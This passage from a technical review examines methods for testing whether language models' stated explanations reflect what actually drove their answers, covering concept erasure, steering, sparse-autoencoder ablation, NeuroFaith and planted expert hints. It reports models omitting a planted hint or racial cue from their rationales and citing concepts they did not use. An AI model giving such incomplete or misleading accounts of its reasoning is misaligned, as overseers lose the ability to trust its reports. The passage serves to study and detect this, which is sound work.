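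Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures, and they derived their directions from synthetic scenarios partly to test whether the edit would transfer to real résumés. It did, across companies and ways of signalling race. It is hard to say why the two studies got different results, because they differ in so many respects. Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer and only at the last token, in much smaller models. They also trained the subspace on decisions from one style of prompt, so it may have captured details of that prompt along with race.

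### Rationales from edited models

The closest evidence on rationales written while a model is being edited comes from a healthcare experiment that added race instead of removing it. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found, in each of two Gemma-2 models, a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to mentions of Black patients. They strengthened it while the model read a clinical note, then asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer "yes" or "no", and explain.

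The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered it by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model. None of the explanations contained words such as "Black" or "racial". In one example, the 2B model first wrote that the patient was African American, then answered "yes" and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons.

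The researchers controlled the cause here and the rationale appears to omit it, but the feature they strengthened also responded to words about incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. Strengthening it may have made the model more likely to predict violence directly, as well as through race. Race may therefore have contributed less than it appears to from the numbers, in which case a rationale that didn't mention race left out less of the cause.

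Ahsan and Wallace also tried removing the feature. When the 2B model wrote invented case histories of cocaine abuse, removing the feature lowered the share of Black patients from 88 to 46 percent. Asking the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64 percent. On realistic clinical notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

One possible reason is that a single feature doesn't hold all of the model's information about race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that steering showed information about race affected a model's mortgage decisions, but that no sparse autoencoder feature for race was found. This suggests that the information was spread over many features. Someone who erased features one at a time in such a model might see no change in its decisions and wrongly conclude that a rationale that left out race was complete.

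## When an explanation names a concept, does removing it change the answer?

The hiring experiments tested for concepts that influenced a decision but were missing from the stated reasons. The opposite error is a false citation, where the explanation cites a concept that made no difference to the decision. If the screening model's explanation cites "limited experience", a researcher can remove information about experience from the answer pass and see whether "no" becomes less likely. NeuroFaith, a method by Bhan and colleagues, automates this kind of check for the concepts an explanation cites. It produces a rate of false citation, but several details of the test make that rate hard to trust.

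### How NeuroFaith scores an explanation

Bhan and colleagues used two classification tasks. AGNews consists of news articles, which the model sorts into world, sport, business, or science and technology. Ledgar consists of contract clauses, which the model sorts into four types, such as amendments and terminations. The researchers also had a list of concepts for each dataset, such as "financial markets" or "notice periods", and labels showing which texts contain them. The test has five steps:

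1. The model classifies a text, and the researchers ask it for a simple explanation of its answer.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and decides which of the listed concepts it cites.
3. For each cited concept, the researchers take the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without it. They subtract λ times this vector from the hidden state at the last token of the text, with λ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and record the probability of the original answer each time.
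4. They fit a straight line to the 11 results, probability = a + bλ. The slope b is the concept's importance, and they set it to zero if it isn't statistically significant at the 1 percent level.
5. The explanation's score is the share of its cited concepts that turn out to be important.

In one example, a model's explanation for a news article cited "sports event" and "athletic competition". Both concepts passed, so the explanation scored 1. An explanation for a contract clause scored 0.67 because two of the three concepts it cited passed.

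The edit affects only the pass that produces the answer. The researchers take the concepts to test from the explanation, and they don't generate a new explanation after the edit.

The table gives the average scores as percentages, separately for texts that the model classified correctly and incorrectly. The scores come from the January 2026 version of the paper. Bhan and colleagues later presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under a slightly different title.

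| Model | AGNews, correct | AGNews, incorrect | Ledgar, correct | Ledgar, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.0 | 92.3 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 | 84.1 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

At face value, the results suggest that explanations often cite concepts the model did not rely on. When Gemma-2 27B classified a contract clause correctly, an average of 47 percent of the concepts in its explanation had no effect that met the test's criterion when removed. For Gemma-2 9B on news articles, however, the figure was only 4 percent.

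Scores did not rise steadily with model size. On AGNews, the 9B Gemma model scored much higher than both the smaller and the larger one. On Ledgar, scores for correct answers fell slightly with each increase in size. Explanations of correct answers scored higher than explanations of incorrect ones in six of the eight comparisons, and Bhan and colleagues suggest that correct answers may rely on relevant concepts more often.

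### Why a concept can pass too easily

The formula has a problem with its sign. Suppose subtracting "athletic competition" lowers the probability of "sport" from 0.90 to 0.60. The concept supported the answer, and the slope b is −0.30. But Bhan and colleagues count a concept as important only if b is positive, which happens when the answer becomes more likely as the concept is subtracted. Read literally, the formula would give higher scores to explanations that cite concepts that made the answer less likely.

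This is probably a slip in the written formula, since it would be odd if taking the sports concepts out of a sports article made "sport" more likely. Bhan and colleagues may have reversed the sign in their code, or used the size of the slope and ignored its direction, but they don't say which. The two choices would give different scores, because ignoring the direction would also include concepts that made the answer less likely.

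The significance test is also a poor measure of importance. Researchers normally use such a test to judge whether chance could have produced a pattern, but here the same edit to the same text gives the same probability every time, apart from rounding. The test therefore mainly measures how well the 11 points fit a straight line. If the probability of "sport" falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.88, the concept passes, even though it hardly matters. If the probability stays at 0.90 for the first ten strengths and drops to 0.10 at full strength, the p-value is about 0.12 and the concept fails. The second case is extreme, but it shows that the test can label a concept a false citation even when that concept decides the answer.

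Because the test for small effects is so lenient, it would help to know how often a random vector passes, but Bhan and colleagues report no such control. A score of 96 percent would be impressive if only 20 percent of random vectors of the same length passed, but it would mean very little if 90 percent did.

However, random directions would not be a sufficient control for AGNews, because many of its concepts nearly restate the answer. Bhan and colleagues list 23 concepts that a probe could detect in Gemma-2 27B, and seven of them concern sport, including "players", "teams", "scores" and "game summaries". Texts that mention teams are mostly sports articles, so the vector for "teams" must largely point from other articles towards sports articles. Subtracting it would make the answer "sport" less likely whether or not the model had relied on the mention of teams.

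One way to reduce this problem is to compute the vector within a single class, by comparing sports articles that mention teams with sports articles that don't. Bhan and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained a probe to tell high-scoring explanations from low-scoring ones, but not for the concepts themselves. The same problem would arise with résumés. Candidates with more experience usually get more interviews, so a vector for experience would also contain much of whatever else makes the model output "yes".

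The edit that Bhan and colleagues call concept erasure subtracts a fixed vector, which shifts all texts equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. A shift is more reasonable here than usual because they test a concept only in texts that contain it. At full strength, the edit moves the average of those texts to the average of texts without the concept. But they subtract at every layer where a probe detects the concept well enough, using vectors from the unedited model. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a hidden state that has already lost the concept can have the same amount subtracted again at a later layer. If the vector were identical at ten successive layers and nothing compensated for the edits, the last hidden state would move ten times as far as intended. Some concepts may therefore pass the test because the edit produced an unusual hidden state.

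As one piece of evidence that the scores are sensible, Bhan and colleagues report that in Gemma-2 2B the test often rejected "companies" as a reason for classifying an article as world news, a reason they consider counterintuitive. But that is a judgement about plausibility, and a reason that seems odd to people can still be faithful. A model might well use the names of oil companies to recognise world news, and a faithful explanation would then mention them.

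### What the score leaves out

NeuroFaith tests only the concepts that an explanation cites, so it can't detect omissions. Suppose the screening model rejects a woman because of her short work history and her gender, but its explanation cites only "limited experience". Removing the concept of experience lowers the probability of "no", so the only cited concept passes and the explanation gets a perfect score, no matter how much gender influenced the decision.

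The obvious extension is to test every concept in the text, including those the explanation doesn't cite. If uncited concepts affected the answer just as often as cited ones, the citations would carry little information about what the model relied on, even if the original score were high. The uncited concepts would also serve as a control, because they come from the same list and the same text.

The test misses some false citations too. To save computation, the second model looks for a concept in the explanation only if the original text contains it, so the test doesn't catch a model that claims an article discusses financial markets when it doesn't. The researchers also left out texts with any concept that a linear probe couldn't detect reliably at any layer, so the scores describe only the concepts that are easiest to find.

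The score also depends on the second model. Its prompt instructs it to count a concept only if the explanation clearly mentions it, but one example in the prompt is looser and counts an explanation that says OECD countries became richer as citing "economic trends". Bhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was 99.5 percent accurate at extracting names from explanations in a different task, but they report no such check for the concepts in news and contracts. If the model counts concepts that the explanations don't cite, some apparent false citations are its errors.

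### Looking for a cited concept without removing it

That other task consists of two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The model has to work out that the director is Ingmar Bergman and then that Bergman was Swedish. Its explanation usually names the person or thing that connects the two steps, so there is one cited concept to check.

This time, Bhan and colleagues used Patchscopes instead of removing the concept. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. For the Gemma models, they took the hidden states from seven layers at the last token of the entity the question starts from, here *Persona*. If any description contained the name given in the explanation, they counted the explanation as faithful.

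Among correct answers, the explanation passed in 48.4 percent of cases for Gemma-2 2B, 60.8 percent for the 9B model and 68.8 percent for the 27B model. Scores therefore rose with model size, unlike in classification. In all the models, including Mistral 7B, 15 to 20 percent of correct answers came with an explanation that named the right connecting link even though no description contained it. The model may have worked out the link only when asked for an explanation, or it may have used the link at a layer or token position the researchers didn't examine.

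One question was who the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse was. The model correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. The descriptions of its hidden states mentioned Noam Chomsky, her actual husband. This looks like a false citation, in which the model used the right person and named the wrong one. But the surname Chomsky is in the question, and the hidden states came from that part of it, so the descriptions might have mentioned Noam Chomsky even if the model did not use him to find the answer.

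As with any probe, finding Bergman's name in a hidden state doesn't show that the answer relied on it.

### Removing features that nobody has labelled

A researcher who doesn't know which concepts might matter can't prepare labels for them. The sparse autoencoders that Wang and colleagues used avoid this problem because they learn features from hidden states without any labels. Their experiment removes the features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. The researchers look for these features at the position where the model gives its answer, and subtract the contribution of all of them from the hidden state at one layer. Their measure of faithfulness is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer:

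Δp = P(answer before removal) − P(answer after removal)

If the removal lowers the model's probability for "B" from 0.85 to 0.20, Δp is 0.65. The experiment included only questions that the model answered the same way in both passes. A high Δp in the direct pass means the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain of thought.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B on four datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), LogiQA (logic questions), and OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy (science questions). As controls, they removed random features that were active only in the direct pass, choosing either as many features as in the shared set or enough to make an edit of the same size. Each cell below gives the average Δp over all layers for the shared features, the control matched in number, and the control matched in edit size, in that order.

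| Model | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 / 0.195 / 0.173 | 0.037 / 0.022 / 0.023 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.479 / 0.088 / 0.076 | 0.124 / 0.017 / 0.017 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.810 / 0.066 / 0.069 | 0.123 / 0.040 / 0.031 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.795 / 0.189 / 0.066 | 0.160 / 0.059 / 0.034 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.924 / 0.178 / 0.139 | 0.169 / 0.096 / 0.066 |

Removing the shared features had a larger effect than removing the control features in every case, but Wang and colleagues overstate the difference by describing the controls' effects as close to zero. For Llama on ARC-Easy, removing an equal number of control features had more than half the effect of removing the shared features.

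That comparison may have been unfair to the control. On ARC-Easy, Llama had an average of 13.5 shared features but only 5.2 others active in the direct pass, too few for the control to remove the same number. Those few may also have been too weak to make an edit of the same size. The evidence is better for Qwen3 1.7B, which had about 48 shared features and 52 others. Removing its shared features had four times the effect of removing the same number of other features.

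Another check suggests that the procedure itself causes part of the effect. In the direct pass, Wang and colleagues also removed features that were active only after the chain of thought. By their formula this should change nothing, because inactive features leave nothing to subtract. The answer's probability still fell by an average of 0.008 to 0.096, depending on the model and dataset. For Qwen3 8B on GSM8K it fell by 0.081, almost half of the effect of removing the shared features. The large effects on ARC-Easy are well above this level, but most of those on GSM8K are not far enough above it to be convincing.

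Wang and colleagues also compared Δp with how similar the active features were in the two passes, splitting the cases at the median of each measure. High similarity raised the chance of a high Δp by a factor of only 1.08, from 50 percent to about 54. Two passes can therefore share many features without the answer depending much on them, just as a probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use.

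A high Δp does not show that the chain of thought gives the real reasons. One example's reasoning includes the sentence "So, the answer is B", which alone could activate features for choosing B that are also active when the model answers directly. Wang and colleagues tested for this by finding the features that respond to each answer letter on its own and not removing them, and the effect barely changed. However, a feature for choosing option B might not respond to an isolated letter, so the test could have missed it. Features common to nearly all multiple-choice questions also mattered for some models. When the researchers removed only the other shared features for Llama on LogiQA, Δp fell from 0.20 to 0.06. For both Qwen models, it didn't fall.

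### Features and labelled concepts

Wang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning mentioned the shared features by using automatically generated descriptions of what each feature responds to. For one LogiQA question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2 9B included one for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet and another for formal examination texts and translations from Chinese. The chain of thought discussed the crisis in folk art but mentioned neither feature.

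Only a few case studies like this one have found that important shared features can go unmentioned, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The researchers also removed all the shared features at a layer together, often dozens at once, so a large effect doesn't show that any particular feature mattered. The feature for Latin spellings may have been active without contributing to the answer, and even if it did contribute, few readers would expect the reasoning to mention it.

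Unlike an unlabelled feature, gender is a concept that researchers choose in advance, because people care whether it influenced the decision. They label examples of it, and after the edit they can use a new probe to check whether gender is still readable. A reader can also check whether the explanation cites it. Researchers describe an unlabelled feature only after finding it, and their description may be wrong or too narrow. The feature may also respond to several things at once, and removing it may leave much of the model's information about any of them in place, as may have happened with race in the healthcare experiment.

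Unlabelled features have an advantage for finding omissions, because they can point to influences that nobody thought to label. If the screening model was found to depend on a feature for career breaks, a researcher could collect labelled résumés with and without breaks and test that concept properly. But if removing all the shared features lowered the probability of "no" from 0.80 to 0.30, the result would not show whether gender was among the causes.

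### Comparing answers and explanations by location

Yeo and colleagues use activation patching, which doesn't require named concepts or features. They change a few words in a question so that the answer should change, then copy hidden states from the original run into the altered run, one at a time. The more a hidden state restores the original answer, the more important it is, and they map this importance by layer and token position. They make a second map for the words of the explanation and score the similarity of the two from −1 to 1. They compared three sizes of Gemma-2 on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. The versions trained to follow instructions scored between 0.11 and 0.51, always higher than the versions without that training. But similar maps only show that the answer and the explanation depend on the same places in the text. If the screening model drew on the words "women's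 robotics club" both to reject a candidate and to explain that she lacked relevant experience, the maps could match closely even if it had rejected her because of her gender.

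## Does the explanation draw on the same information as the answer?

Eftekharizadeh tested this by planting a bias in the prompt, so that the influence on the answer was known, and then erasing information about the bias while the model explained its answer. The experiment did not establish that the explanations used this information, but the edits were so narrow that the result is hardly evidence that they didn't.

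### A wrong opinion from an expert

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Before each question, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the question and concluded that the answer was, for example, (A). The named option was always wrong. The models also answered every question without the sentence, to measure how often they chose that option anyway.

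The expert's opinion raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, it raised the rate by 29.7 points. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

The explanations rarely gave the expert as a reason. The mention rate was 0.4 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.4 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, 1.8 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. The 6.4 percent figure overstates Qwen3-8B's openness, because many of its mentions came from cases where it had rejected the expert's view. It mentioned the expert in 16.7 percent of those cases, but in only 3.1 percent of the cases where it had given the expert's answer.

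*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same pattern with other hints. Models without special training almost never credited the hint when asked to explain their answers. Anthropic's Opus read the same transcripts and explained the answers as an outsider. In a test of whether models defer to the user, Opus credited the hint almost every time, even when it had made no difference. An explanation that names the hint may therefore be only a good guess from the text.

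In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the explanations clearly omitted a cause, but the omission alone can't show whether the explanation pass used it.

### Erasing the expert's choice

For the erasure test, the prompt contains the expert's sentence, the question, the answer (A), which matches the expert's choice, and the words "Why did you choose (A)? Because". A second version of each prompt, used for comparison, keeps the answer at (A) but has the expert name a different wrong option, such as (C).

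Eftekharizadeh edits the hidden state at the token from which the model produces its answer. Before the edit, this hidden state is the same in the answer and explanation passes because it doesn't depend on later text. The edit therefore changes something the answer pass computed and the explanation pass can read through attention.

To find a direction for the expert's choice, one subtracts the hidden state for "the expert says A" from the hidden state for "the expert says C" on the same question. This cancels whatever the two have in common, such as the topic. The difference d is then modelled as

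d = β_C − β_A + noise

where each option has one vector β that is the same for all questions. A least-squares fit finds the vectors that best match all the differences together. Questions that compare A with B, and B with C, therefore also help to estimate the difference between A and C. The cue direction for a question is β_C − β_A, scaled to length 1 and estimated only from other questions.

An earlier attempt used one direction for all questions and failed before any edit was made. The expert can name up to seven options, and the 20 questions in that attempt involved 14 different pairs of them. One question accounted for 84 percent of the average.

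The version with a vector for each option explained between 94 and 97 percent of the squared size of the differences on questions left out of the fit (an out-of-fold R² of 0.94 to 0.97). The best layer was layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in the other models.

There are two edits. Erasing is ablation, which removes the part of the hidden state along the cue direction v. Replacing sets v·h to the value it has when the expert names the other option. To measure the effect, Eftekharizadeh compares the model's probabilities for the next token after "Because" in three cases: p(t) without an edit, p*(t) with the edit, and p′(t) when the expert's sentence really names the other option. The effect is

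Δ = Σ (p*(t) − p(t)) u(t) / Σ (p′(t) − p(t)) u(t), where u(t) = log p′(t) − log p(t)

and both sums run over every possible token. Δ is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if it moves the probabilities as far as changing the expert's sentence does, which can be called the natural change.

Suppose the only possible next words are "the" and "it". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.60 when the expert says A and 0.50 when the expert says C. An edit that lowers the probability of "the" from 0.60 to 0.59 produces a tenth of that difference, so Δ is 0.10. The natural change can be small. In development work, the KL divergence between the two versions' probabilities was 0.074.

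### What the edits did

The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the natural change, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | R² on unseen questions | Erasing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
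| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |

The expert's choice was almost perfectly readable in all four models, but every edit had an effect of less than 1 percent. Erasing in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect. In the two-word example, an effect of 0.28 percent would lower the probability of "the" from 0.6000 to 0.5997.

A tiny effect can still show that the explanation pass used the information, if other edits don't produce the same effect. Eftekharizadeh first compared erasing the cue direction with erasing random directions drawn to match how the hidden states vary. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the random directions shifted the probabilities by an average of 0.07 percent the opposite way, and erasing the cue direction had a reliably larger effect in all three sets of random draws. Based on this comparison alone, a researcher could have reported that the explanation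 drew on the expert's choice.

The second control was a direction fitted to shuffled labels. If the expert's choice changed from A to C in one question, shuffling might relabel this as a change from D to B, and relabel the next question differently. The hidden states stay the same. Fitting to these wrong labels gives a direction that is supposed to lead from A to C but doesn't reflect the real difference between them.

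Erasing the shuffled-label directions, which served as a control, reproduced between 61 and 76 percent of the effect of erasing the cue direction. Eftekharizadeh had decided before looking at the test data that a control must reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, so the result did not meet the threshold.

The shuffled-label control is stricter than the random one. A random direction mostly reflects whatever varies most among the hidden states, which could be the topic of the question. A shuffled-label direction is built entirely from pairs of prompts in which only the expert's choice changed, so it reflects how the hidden states respond to a change in the expert's sentence, whichever options are involved. If erasing it has nearly the same effect as erasing the correctly labeled direction, most of the effect doesn't depend on having the right pair of options.

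The failure depends on the threshold, however. The cue direction had a larger effect than the shuffled-label directions in all three draws, by 0.07 to 0.11 percent of the natural change, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them. Some of the effect may therefore be specific to the expert's choice, but that portion would be very small.

Erasing had no detectable effect in either Qwen model. In Qwen3-1.7B, random directions moved the probabilities more than the cue direction did, by 0.46 percent on average. Replacing had a statistically significant effect in Qwen3-8B, but it was about a hundredth of a percent of the natural change.

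### What shuffled labels leave in

A direction computed from shuffled labels can overlap with the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this overlap for a direction that made Qwen3-14B less likely to go along with a user's mistaken view. They computed the real direction from 128 pairs of examples and made 320 control directions by randomly swapping the two examples in each pair. They took the cosine between each control and the real direction. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

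About a quarter of the controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, whereas ordinary random directions mostly stayed within 0.03 of zero. Controls closer to the real direction had larger effects when added to the hidden states, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Four controls had a larger effect than the real direction, but all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they are hardly evidence that an unrelated direction works just as well. Collecting more pairs would not necessarily reduce the overlap, because the random sum shrinks in every direction at about the same rate.

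The problem is worse for erasure because erasing along v and erasing along −v are the same edit, whereas adding v and adding −v have different effects. A control with a cosine of −0.9 therefore removes almost the same information as one with a cosine of 0.9. In the data from Luo and colleagues, opposite directions were about as common as aligned ones, so roughly half of the controls would have overlapped strongly in this sense.

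Eftekharizadeh reports no cosines between the two kinds of direction, but there is reason to expect some overlap. Seven option vectors can differ along at most six dimensions, and in Llama-3.2-3B these accounted for about 95 percent of the differences used to build both kinds of direction. The shuffled-label directions should therefore lie mostly within the same six dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.4 or −0.4. They probably still carried some real information about the expert's choice, so the 61 to 76 percent figure may overstate how much of the effect was unrelated to that choice.

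Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the results, which requires no further runs of the model. An effect can pass this kind of control, as in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), where steering directions shifted the intended behaviours by 0.124 on average, while directions computed from shuffled labels had effects close to zero.

### The size of the edit, and the one pass

A control erasure should remove about as much from the hidden state as erasing the cue direction does. If it removes much less, erasing the cue may have a larger effect only because it removes more, and if it removes much more, the comparison may hide a real effect of the cue. Using directions of equal length doesn't ensure a match. For a hidden state of (10, 1), erasing along the unit vector (1, 0) removes 10, while erasing along the unit vector (0, 1) removes only 1.

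Eftekharizadeh therefore audited the edits after the test. The size of an erasing edit is |v·h|, and the size of a replacing edit is the distance along v between the hidden states for the two versions of the prompt. The audit did not change any result, but it shows which comparisons are fair.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the shuffled-label directions removed between 0.83 and 1.04 times as much as erasing the cue direction, so they did not reproduce its effect by making larger edits. Erasing the random directions removed about 1.9 times as much but did not move the probabilities the same way, so the cue direction's advantage over them can't be due to a larger edit either. In Qwen3-8B, both controls removed more than the cue direction, by factors of about 1.6 and 3.4, which may be why erasing them had larger effects.

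One result, in Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test. Replacing the cue direction's component moved the probabilities by 0.05 percent of the natural change, and the shuffled-label directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of that effect. But the shuffled-label edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the cue direction's, and the random-direction edits were less than a tenth as large. If an edit's effect is proportional to its size, shuffled-label edits as large as the cue direction's would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 percent of the effect, and the result might well have failed the test.

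This imbalance is hard to avoid when replacing, because the edit is as large as the difference between the two versions of the prompt along the chosen direction. The cue direction is fitted to follow that difference, so almost any other direction will produce a smaller edit. A fairer test would scale the edits to equal size in advance, which Eftekharizadeh leaves to a separate study.

Erasure in the same model shows how easily such small effects can appear on one set of questions and not on another. On the questions used to settle the design, erasure had an effect of 0.18 percent, and neither control had a detectable effect. On the test questions, the effect of erasure was −0.06 percent, with an interval that included zero.

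### Copying activations from the answer pass

In development work on 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh also copied activations from the answer pass into the explanation pass. This moved the probabilities by 19.4 percent of the natural change, far more than erasing ever did. But copying from a run in which the expert named a different option moved them by 18.9 percent, so the effect barely depended on which option the expert had named.

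The copied activations were landing in the wrong places, so those from the expert's sentence ended up on words of the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this by using a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the expert's opinion. The difference between copying from the two runs was then −0.2 percent, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.2 percent. This rules out a large effect of the expert's choice through these components, but not one of a few percent.

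### Why the result is "not established"

Eftekharizadeh decided in advance that a failed test would count only as "not established". This is the right reading for this design, because the edit could have had almost no effect even if the explanations relied heavily on the expert's choice.

The main reason is that the expert's sentence is still in the prompt. The edit changes one hidden state at one layer and leaves the hidden states for that sentence intact. The explanation pass can still draw on those states for the expert's choice, and later layers can restore the choice at the edited position.

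The edit also removes only one direction, while the expert's choice can take up to seven values. If the direction is accurate, erasing it makes "the expert says A" and "the expert says C" look the same on average at that point, but the hidden state can still show that the expert didn't say B or D. That may be enough of a clue to the expert's choice when the model is explaining why it chose A.

It is also unclear whether layers 2 and 3 are the right place to edit. Eftekharizadeh chose them because the expert's choice was most readable there, but information may be easiest to read near the start of the network because the model has hardly processed it yet. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, removing the features shared by the direct answer and the chain of thought generally mattered most in the middle to late layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adding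 a concept made Claude Opus 4.1 accept a forced reply as its own only when it was added within a certain range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly past the middle. Those edits were different from this one, but they suggest that editing a later layer could have given a different result.

A positive result would also have been ambiguous. When the expert's choice changes from A to C and the answer stays at A, the expert stops agreeing with the answer. A model that used only whether the expert agreed, and not which option the expert named, could produce the same shift when explaining the answer. The test also includes questions on which the model had originally rejected the expert's view, so it had to justify an answer it never gave. Llama-3.2-1B, which had the only passing result, had rejected the expert's view on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions.

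The written explanations provide little evidence on this question. Erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B measurably changed only 10 of 335 explanations, and erasing a control direction also changed three to five of those 10, depending on which control direction was drawn. Erasure causes only small shifts, which rarely change a word under greedy decoding.

An injected opinion is also easier to trace than a bias the model learned in training, because the researcher knows which words carry the information and can change them. A screening model's response to gender may draw on many parts of a résumé at once, so failing to find one narrow route from the expert's sentence to the explanation is weak evidence about such a bias.

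There is better evidence of a link in models trained to explain themselves. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how hints affect its answers, using labels based on its behaviour before training. Its behaviour shifted somewhat during training, so some labels became outdated. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time, even though the labels described the old behaviour. This happened only when the training also kept the model's answers close to the original ones.

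## What happens to the conclusions when the concept is only partly removed?

If an edit removes only part of a concept, the model can still use the rest, and researchers may wrongly conclude that an answer didn't rely on the concept. Leakage is concept information that a model can still use after an edit, like the expert's opinion that stayed in the prompt in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. The concept can survive in the edited hidden state in a nonlinear form, or later layers can recompute it. Other token positions can also hold copies of it, including the positions of words the model has just written.

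### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) that takes one of four equally common values. Class A consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded. LEACE subtracts the part of the hidden state that covaries with the label, which is zero here, so all four points stay unchanged. But the product x₁x₂ still identifies the class without error, because it is 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

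A language model doesn't even need to multiply. Many MLPs contain units that replace negative numbers with zero, and two of these are enough:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This sum is 2 for class A and 0 for class B. A linear probe that fails before such a layer can therefore succeed after it.

A linear rule can also do better than chance on the original points. Guessing A whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1 gets (1, 1) and both B points right and only (−1, −1) wrong. This 75 percent accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex loss. With x₁ + x₂ − 1 as the score, the average logistic loss is about 1.00, whereas predicting 50 percent for every point gives 0.69. The misclassified point scores −3, and its penalty outweighs the gains on the other three. A probe trained on logistic loss would end up with weights of zero, so a researcher looking for this leak has to search directly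 for good cut-offs.

The opposite problem arises when guardedness is only approximate, as it usually is on new data. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* describes a classifier that always assigns the correct label a probability slightly above 0.5. If that probability is 0.51, the classifier's loss is 0.67, hardly better than guessing, but its accuracy is 100 percent.

The four points can also leak the class within a subgroup. Suppose x₁ is 1 for qualified applicants and −1 for the rest. Among the qualified, x₂ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a linear probe can predict the class perfectly. Among the unqualified the signs are reversed, so a single linear probe for all applicants fails. Pont and Garth check for this leakage by training a separate probe within each task class (here, qualified and unqualified). They found that low linear leakage overall doesn't generally mean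 low leakage within each task class, and that most methods still leaked heavily within task classes on the biographies in Bias in Bios. A screening model that processes strong and weak résumés differently could use this information.

Nonlinear probes can also recover a concept from real hidden states after linear erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to hidden states from the middle layer of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover the erased concept. On average, the network was about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label. The result depended heavily on the concept. Linear methods had already removed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, while gender was the hardest to remove.

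### When a linear guarantee is enough

The guarantee is most useful when only a linear output layer follows the edit. That layer gives each possible token a score, called a logit, which is a linear function of the hidden state. If the mean hidden state is the same for women and men, the mean of each logit is too, whatever the layer's weights.

However, two classes with equal average logits can get different decisions. Suppose the model answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. In the four-point example, it would answer "yes" for half of class A and none of class B.

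*Log-linear Guardedness* rules this out with a stronger condition. It proves that, under this condition, the labels from a linear yes-or-no classifier reveal no more about a two-valued concept than the guarded hidden states do. The theorem is about probes that can output only two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a cut-off a hidden state is on. The four points don't meet the condition, because such a probe could use the rule that gets three of them right.

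A related result in the same paper limits how much a linear yes-or-no decision can differ between groups. If there are equally many women and men, and no linear cut-off predicts gender with more than 52 percent accuracy, then the share of yes decisions can differ between the groups by at most 4 percentage points. With a larger gap, one could predict gender from the decision with more than 52 percent accuracy. The four data points reach this limit exactly, with an accuracy of 75 percent and a gap of 50 percentage points.

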